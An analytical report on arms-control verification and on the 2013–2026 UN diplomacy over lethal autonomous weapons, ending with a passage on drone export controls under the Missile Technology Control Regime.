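Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension alone, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed access to the presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security sites like these, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials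 took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without using inspectors. The ships took years to build in open yards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The powers reached no such agreement on armies and aircraft, since reservists could quickly become soldiers and airliners could become bombers. Inspections could have worked, as even France admitted after the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing British promises of protection if inspectors saw how little it had.

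During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count missile silos from space. Satellites were not enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because the missiles it covered were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. A later plan gave inspectors access to one factory, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed the treaty.

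The interwar and INF cases are the best evidence for the theory, because governments at the time gave the reasons it predicts. Iraq is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. But Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam, so it might have rejected any inspection result. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the share of that spending caused by the trade-off is unknown.

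### Where drones and targeting software fall

Much military technology has a similar civilian version, which makes cheating easier to disguise. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapon technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see.

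| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft, drones until 2006: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

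Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Drones moved into it as cheap commercial models spread and armed forces found more uses for them. An inspector checking a civilian factory for hidden military production might learn how to bomb it in a war, or how its batteries work. The only agreement the study finds in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification.

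The classification also casts doubt on part of Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the main change was in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and long-range missiles from similar pads, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos that were easy to tell apart from space launch pads. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles probably both helped, but investing in surveillance improves only the satellites.

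Targeting software also belongs in the dead zone, though there is less evidence for this. The study excludes components and support systems, so it includes no past cases of such software. Vaynman and Volpe forecast that military AI will be hard to tell from civilian AI without access to its inner workings, and that states will refuse this access because the same algorithms serve many other purposes. An army or a traffic department could use the same program to pick out trucks in video. Autonomous weapons pose a further problem that the two dimensions do not capture, because an inspector who has correctly identified a drone as military still has to find out which of its military modes the army will use.

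The failure to limit drones is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because states in deadlock over drones would have rejected limits even with perfect inspections. Vaynman and Volpe allow for this by claiming only that technology makes agreement harder, other things being equal.

### Sealed records of each attack

Nobody can show in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, so Gubrud and Altmann propose a five-step scheme for checking, after an attack, that a person ordered it.

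1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device at the station computes a "hash" of this record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The station sends the hash to the weapon, where a second device logs the time of firing. The command must come before the shot.
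4. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks and a delay of months, so that the records no longer help an enemy. He also suggests grounds for suspicion, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm with more independent groups than operators could plausibly steer. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

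The scheme's great strength is that it reveals very little information. However, a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the device sealed it. It cannot show that the operator thought about the target before pressing the button, or that the video was genuine when it was sealed. A state could also keep a second fleet without the devices. Investigators would then have to discover an unrecorded attack and prove whose drone carried it out, which is hard when both sides fly similar models.

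Drones that destroy themselves in the attack are particularly hard to check. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before impact, but jamming can cut that link, and jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy. An honest state would then have gaps in its records that look like those of a state that cheated. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to work out rules for such weapons and systematically study ways of cheating.

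### Other ways of checking

Inspectors could also watch development and testing. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials under autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide large-scale trials. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they combine sealed records with routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, test, build and store remotely operated weapons. This would work best against large programmes, such as swarms meant to attack warships, but it would also show a rival how well the weapons perform. A developer of small drones could avoid much of this scrutiny by testing in simulation, or by flying the recognition software on unarmed aircraft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years,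 but expects a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy to be large obstacles. It warns that inspectors may not know what to look for when the weapon is new.

Wreckage is easier to get, because the state that built the weapon cannot refuse access to it. Gubrud and Altmann list forensic investigation among their measures but do not work it out in detail. A recovered drone might contain a processor powerful enough to recognise targets, or lack any radio through which a pilot could have steered it. Its memory might hold the targeting program, but the builder can encrypt or erase that memory, and the explosion may destroy it. Examiners would more often learn what the drone could do than which mode it was in when it struck. They may also belong to the side that was attacked, so other governments would want a neutral laboratory to confirm the findings.

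Limits on visible features avoid the software problem. Altmann says a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounts under the wings. He thinks it is too late for such a ban because about 40 countries own armed drones. A narrower treaty could still cap the number of large armed drones and require states to exchange photographs, weights and sizes, as European states already do for tanks. Such rules would reveal few military secrets, but they would miss most small attack drones, which don't need missile mounts.

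More recent proposals put the check inside the weapon's computer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove which software is running or block forbidden uses. A state could stop the reporting whenever it liked, so a chip that also enforces rules would constrain it more, unless mechanics replaced the chip at the start of a war. Aarne and Petrie don't resolve how to prevent such a replacement, or how a rival could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon. They also doubt that a chip could distinguish whether the drone it controls is dropping packages or bombs.

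*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a chip that would work without a radio link. The operator loads rules onto the drone before launch, the chip checks each manoeuvre against them, and the drone transmits a verifiable record when it reconnects. The paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue flight. A drone that explodes on its target never reconnects, so the record would be lost in the cases that matter most here.

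Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI and using safeguards against tampering. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Such monitoring seems more promising for large command systems than for drones, because software that recognises vehicles can run on a small, cheap chip.

All these schemes try to separate evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls for "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what a monitoring tool collects. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, extends the idea to whole agreements on AI training and warns that better analysis can undo the protection. Each report may be harmless alone, but software that combines years of reports with satellite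 images could reveal how fast a rival can mobilise. With sealed records, the number and timing of the hashes would show how often an army attacks, even without the videos, unless the organisation kept the hashes secure or received them in batches.

### Banning the weapon or banning the act

What anyone has to check depends largely on whether a rule forbids states to build or keep a weapon (a rule on possession) or forbids certain ways of fighting with it (a rule on use).

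| | Rule on possession | Rule on use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | No state may own drones able to select targets by themselves | A person must order every drone attack |
| Evidence needed | What the software can do | How a particular attack happened |
| When a breach shows | Before a war, if inspectors can find it | After someone has suffered the attack |
| What a state keeps | No lawful stockpile | Weapons that it can switch to autonomous mode at any time |

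Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone, and accept that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. The delay also weakens deterrence. But for autonomous mode, the alternative is a rule whose breach nobody can detect. The 1925 Geneva Protocol similarly prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, because use was what other states could most easily observe. States did not add a ban on owning chemical weapons, with inspections, until 1993.

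Rules on use have often failed when they got in the way of fighting. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), states at first kept to limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, then abandoned them when they proved impractical in war. A rule that a person must order every attack would come under the same pressure whenever jamming cut the radio link. The rule would be easier to keep if it let a drone continue to a target that a person had already chosen. A mixed treaty could therefore limit ownership of the large systems that observers can recognise and apply rules on use to everything else. Even without a treaty, sealed records might help a state support its own public pledge with evidence.

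### Treaties that work without inspectors

Advocates of a ban can reply that states comply with several weapons treaties that have no inspectors. The clearest example is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Gubrud and Altmann also cite the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. CNAS counts the laser ban among the agreements that have worked remarkably well.

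The laser ban shows that a treaty can succeed without formal verification, but it had advantages that a ban on autonomous weapons would lack. CNAS points out that armies gave up little, because the protocol still lets them dazzle an enemy temporarily, which has much the same effect in battle. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G was small, so even weak monitoring could deter cheating. Autonomy lets a weapon react faster than its operator and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio, and armies have no harmless substitute for either ability. The line between temporary and permanent blindness is also clear, and soldiers with the same unusual eye injury would soon attract attention, whereas a drone strike leaves the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target.

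Other weapons treaties have a mixed record. Campaign groups monitor the landmine ban through published reports, and Gubrud and Altmann regard them as its real verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to demand a surprise "challenge inspection", but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The same study describes the Biological Weapons Convention as notoriously violated. Not every ban needs formal inspection, but doing without it is much riskier when the weapon is valuable and easy to hide. The case for doing without it is strongest for a narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if armies decide that such weapons add little to what remotely piloted drones already do.

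How much checking is enough is partly a political choice. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to avoid opposing it openly. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation of how many inspections were needed. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

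## Why has the United Nations not produced a binding treaty on autonomous weapons?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so any government can block a treaty it dislikes without having to call it unverifiable. Around 100 governments backed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The consensus rule explains most of what happened next, but not why the majority stayed in a forum where it kept losing, or why the objectors took so much trouble over texts that would not have bound them.

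### From expert meetings to a draft

The subject reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, its independent expert on unlawful killings, called on governments to halt work on robots that choose whom to kill until they had agreed on rules. Campaign groups formed a coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, to press for a ban. That November the CCW parties agreed to discuss the matter. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, any party can attend the group, and diplomats do much of the talking.

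In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because nobody can hold a machine accountable. States should review new weapons, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess the risks during design. Rules should not hold back peaceful technology. The principles also describe the CCW as a suitable forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Russia and Austria could both accept the principles because they do not ban any weapon or set a standard that weapons must meet.

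Many states wanted treaty negotiations by the time of the 2021 review conference, but the conference instead instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties went a little further and asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed diplomats to draft possible treaty articles without any state having to agree that there would be a treaty.

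This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The 128 states had little time to reach agreement. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal session over the three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript.

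Even so, support for his text grew. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that agreed, 66 of them CCW parties. The parties did little with this support at their own annual meeting in November 2025. They skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

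### The two tiers

Most supporters of a treaty want one with two tiers, which a Swiss delegate described in September 2026 as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The prohibitions would cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or whose effects the user cannot foresee or control. States could keep other autonomous weapons under conditions that might include limits on targets, area and duration; proper testing; trained operators; and a way to switch the weapon off.

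Under a two-tier treaty, a drone that hunts army trucks would be regulated but lawful to use if a commander confined it for half an hour to a stretch of desert road without civilian traffic. The treaty would probably ban the drone outright if its software kept revising its targeting criteria after launch, so that the commander could not say what it would attack.

This structure appeals to governments with opposing views because it leaves open how much the prohibitions add to existing law. If they cover only weapons that are already illegal, they restate the law, and the treaty's value lies in the conditions it sets on other autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants the prohibitions to include every autonomous weapon that targets people, which many governments would regard as a new rule. Much of the dispute over single words in 2026 was about whether the prohibitions should go beyond existing law.

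### What the governments want

The United States favors guidelines over a treaty, arguing first that international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. The best argument for it is that "explainable" and "predictable" have no settled meaning in the law of war. A treaty that used these words might make a weapon unlawful because nobody can explain its neural network, even if it spares civilians better than any alternative. Guidelines can also change as engineers learn, whereas amending a treaty takes years. The objection to undefined words is a good argument against particular drafting but a weaker one against a treaty as such, because negotiators can define their terms.

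Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for "preventive" restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form. This position has some merit, because a method of control that suits an army with secure satellite links may be useless to one without them. But it would also leave states unable to show that another state's choice was wrong.

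India has long called a binding treaty premature while states cannot agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. Its strongest argument, which it has also made about nuclear weapons since the 1960s, is that rules written while a few countries are ahead tend to preserve their lead. Israel depends on automated defences against rockets that leave only seconds to react, and it has urged the CCW to keep an open mind about weapons that might strike more accurately than people do. The need for fast defences justifies exempting such systems more than it justifies rejecting all rules.

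China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. Since 2018 it has also said that it favours a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the definition lets China support a ban while building almost anything else. The argument for China's approach is that a narrow ban that includes every great power may be worth more than a broad one without them, and later conferences could widen it.

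France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 and later joined other European states in promoting the two-tier approach. Britain has generally held that existing law is adequate, and in September it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support". All three have reason to keep the United States in the talks, because their forces expect to fight beside American ones, and a treaty without Russia would not restrict the arsenal that worries them most. But keeping both countries involved lets the governments that want the least regulation determine how fast the talks move.

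Ukraine is fighting a larger army that jams its drones, and it would lose the most if it followed a rule that Russia broke. At the September 2025 session, Ukraine, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States were among the states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the campaign for a protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Every year of delay gives armies more autonomous weapons and more reasons to depend on them, so a later treaty would require governments to give up more. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. That is probably right, though setting a deadline does not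 persuade governments that prefer no treaty to accept one.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise warns that these weapons are already in use and spreading fast. Its best argument is still the legal one, that states interpret the same law differently. Voluntary guidelines would let each government keep its own interpretation.

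### What disappeared in September 2026

The experts' text had been shrinking for months before the final session. At consultations in January, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. On 3 September, the day before the group's mandate ended, In den Bosch announced that he had deleted a paragraph. Some governments rejected its use of "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues.

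The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also a machine transcript, records how delegates responded to what remained. France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum and asked others not to dilute it. Brazil said that diluting it further would be untenable.

The document was diluted the next day, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it in a closed session without UN cameras or campaigners. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays this from *The Washington Post*, which relied on documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. The *Post* attributed the first three deletions below to the two delegations. Human Rights Watch reported the others and also blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

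| What went | What difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Weapons must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | States fall back on the general law, which sets no such standard in those words |
| A person must review targets that AI has identified before an attack | Human control stays, but nothing fixes the moment at which a person exercises it |
| Users must take ethical considerations into account | A critic has to show that a weapon is unlawful, and cannot rely on its being wrong |
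| References to design and development | The text has less to ask of engineers and manufacturers |
| References to explainability and traceability | Investigators may find it harder to reconstruct a mistaken strike |
| International law in general, now narrowed to humanitarian law | Human rights law, which matters most outside battlefields, drops out |

Some of these cuts can reasonably be defended on legal grounds. The CCW is a humanitarian-law treaty, and In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard all the terms in his draft as agreed. Deleting the review of targets is harder to justify legally, because such a review looks like a practical way to meet the duty to verify targets.

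Neither government answered the *Post*'s questions, so the attribution relies on other people's accounts. Austria's statement to the preparatory meeting a few days later partly supports these accounts. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced important deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations.

The adopted report still requires "control and human judgement", restricts weapons that armies cannot use within the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

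There is a disagreement behind even the agreed description of the weapons. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final report instead describes a combination "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without intervention by a human operator. According to In den Bosch, the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

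*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, doubts this. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it, so the two operate together but are not functionally integrated. If any of several sensors in a network might supply the target, all of them could count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to legally review each one. Perhaps no delegation intended that. Vague wording makes consensus easier because each government can interpret it differently, but the next negotiators then discover that their interpretations conflict.

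### Ninety-eight states and 163 votes

Supporters of a treaty cite two large numbers, one for votes urging negotiations and one for states that support a binding treaty. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Three weeks later, in Geneva, campaigners published their own tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

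| Count | Who is in it | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, August 2026 | States recorded by campaigners, 66 of them CCW parties | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' text |
| 163, October 2026 | UN members in a formal vote, whether or not they belong to the CCW | That the CCW should negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 98, November 2026 | States recorded by campaigners during the Geneva conference | Supporting a binding instrument, or being open to negotiating one |

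The 163 votes are firmer evidence because governments cast them on the record, but they were for a weaker proposition, which a state that wanted voluntary guidelines could also support. The figure of 98 bears more directly on support for a binding treaty, although Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" one, which is more cautious than the campaign's headline. Neither number measures how many governments would sign a treaty that the great powers had rejected. Hardin's result on arms races suggests that a state can vote for limits on everyone and still prefer an exemption for itself.

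Some countries have also changed their votes. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and India voted against it. In 2026 the United States was among the five opponents, which no longer included India. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the six months before September.

### The last night in Geneva

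Before the review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, had proposed that states negotiate a protocol and finish the draft by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. Russia delayed the conference's opening on Monday by blocking the agenda, but a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. A dozen states wanted to finish within one year.

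*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording next. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and by Thursday evening all the operative parts were in brackets.

| When | What was on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
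| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
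| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The talks were due to end at six on Friday evening but ran until after four the next morning. Løvold works for the Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty, and his article is openly partisan about the result. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, supports the broad outline of his account. The reporter saw a draft on Friday in which states were asked only to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", and wrote that Russia repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose small amendments.

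A scale of possible mandates, from 0 (commits nobody to anything) to 10 (launches a strong treaty), helps explain why a majority of this size gave way at every step. Suppose Russia would rather see the conference fail than accept anything above 3, while the majority would rather see it fail than accept anything below 1. Any mandate they agree on must then fall between 1 and 3. These limits don't depend on how many states want a 10, so recruiting a ninety-eighth supporter would not move them.

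Where the result falls within that range depends on who fears failure more. On Friday Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in public that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". This was an honest plea for compromise, but it also showed Russia that the majority would settle for very little. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Nobody outside the Russian government can check what the instructions were, but if other delegates believe that a delegate cannot concede, the burden of conceding falls on them. Political scientists call this a two-level game, because each negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with a government at home.

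Russia still had a reason to avoid failure, though. In September it had called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A collapse would have given the majority a reason to move to a forum without a veto. That probably helps explain why Russia accepted the word "instrument" and a two-year limit at all.

The United States' role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text during the week, but the early-morning objections he reports are Russian. The United States may not have needed to object if Russia was already doing so.

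### What the new mandate requires

The Group of Governmental Experts must draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties decide on its legal form only after the drafting. Because both the group and the parties work by consensus, an objecting state can resist a strong provision during drafting, oppose the recommendation, and block the protocol itself.

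The verb that Russia fought over may matter less than it seemed at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty. The noun is the more serious loss, because "an instrument" could take almost any form, whereas a mandate to elaborate a protocol would have settled the legal form.

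Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". It is a step beyond the 2023 mandate, because the group must now produce a whole instrument rather than formulate elements of one. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The 2027 draft will give an early sign of the talks' direction by whether it uses "shall", the usual treaty wording for a binding obligation.

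### Leaving the CCW

Governments frustrated with the CCW have twice negotiated treaties outside it. In May 1996 a review conference tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines without banning them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text. The organisers allowed only states that accepted the aim of a ban to participate fully, and the final negotiating conference, in Oslo, could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. At Oslo the United States asked for several exceptions, including one for Korea. The other states refused, and the United States had no veto. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

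The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. The CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway began separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. According to the United Nations record of the 2006 conference, the Austrian delegate also regretted that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had ended without a protocol.

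A treaty negotiated outside the CCW can strengthen its members' bargaining position within it. In 2011 the United States and other large producers tried to pass a weaker CCW protocol that would have permitted newer cluster munitions. Supporters of the 2008 ban blocked it, because they would still have the ban if the talks failed. On the scale above, the minimum they would accept had risen from 1 to perhaps 6.

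The General Assembly could instead convene a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a majority might support a treaty on autonomous weapons too, but those states voted to send the question to the CCW, and some may have voted yes for that reason.

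### Would a treaty without the main producers matter?

Britain, France, Germany and Italy all gave something up when they joined the landmine treaty. Italy had been one of the largest exporters of mines, and the treaty's members have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. This partly answers the objection that such treaties attract only governments that never meant to use the weapon.

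The treaties also seem to have affected some producers in countries that did not join them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 after years of criticism and falling orders. Yet the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023, Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions throughout the war, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty. Stigma appears to restrain governments only until they think they need a weapon. It is difficult to say how much of the earlier restraint came from stigma and how much from twenty relatively peaceful years.

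In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2021) doubt that the strategy behind the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions suits autonomous weapons. Campaigners can show people a landmine and a photograph of someone injured by one, but autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, so it is much harder to say what a ban would cover. The argument that a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a child worked against mines partly because mines were not going to get better at it. Targeting software may improve, which would undermine a campaign based on its mistakes. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to demand human control over the use of force, and to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

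Some of this is now out of date. Armies now use weapons with autonomous functions, a group of states leads the diplomatic effort, and even the weakened September text requires human control and judgement. Victims of autonomous weapons are still hard to identify, because a wound does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target. The military value of these weapons has become an even greater obstacle. By the late 1990s most armies thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but few now think they can manage without drones that resist jamming.

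A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore depend heavily on a middle group of producers, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Turkey. Without them, it would mostly bind countries that have few such weapons to give up. If the Europeans joined, it would constrain a growing arms industry, and the United States would have to consider what its allies could lawfully do in joint operations. The Europeans are unlikely to accept broad limits soon because of the war in Ukraine. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict them less, since they could still use autonomous weapons against vehicles and incoming drones.

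The opponents' behaviour is some evidence that a treaty without them would have an effect. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and declined to join. Instead, the United States made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries over a non-binding text, and the US and Russian delegations to Geneva each included about ten legal experts. They more likely did this because they expected an agreed standard to influence their allies or gradually become customary international law, though it may have been routine diplomacy.

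Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The new mandate makes that harder until the end of 2028, because any government reluctant to break with the United States or Russia can say that talks are already under way.

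## What limits the sale and use of armed drones, and have the limits held?

The CCW's talks on autonomy do not cover armed drones that a person steers, so the limits on these drones are mostly agreements about whom to sell them to and national rules about when a government's own forces may fire. The sales agreements held back American exports of large drones for years, but they did much less to slow the spread of armed drones because buyers found other sellers and cheaper designs.

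### A missile rule that caught aircraft

In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the regime's guidelines put a drone in Category I, the most sensitive group, if it can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg.

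Members should apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer wants them for, and approve them only on rare occasions. Before approving one, a member must get a binding promise from the buyer's government not to pass on the drone, or copies of it, without consent. Members have more freedom over Category II exports, which include drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

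The regime covers drones because in 1987 they resembled missiles more than aircraft. Most of them flew one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles, or watched an area at very short range, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) point out in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. A modern Reaper stays in the air for many hours, fires its weapons and flies home. Approximate figures for some well-known drones show how badly the regime's two thresholds now fit.

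| Drone | Payload | Range | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | Category I |
| Wing Loong II (China) | 480 kg | Over 1,000 km | Just below Category I |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | Over 300 km | Category II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg | Over 1,000 km | Category II |
| Small quadcopter with a warhead | 1–3 kg | 10–20 km | Neither |

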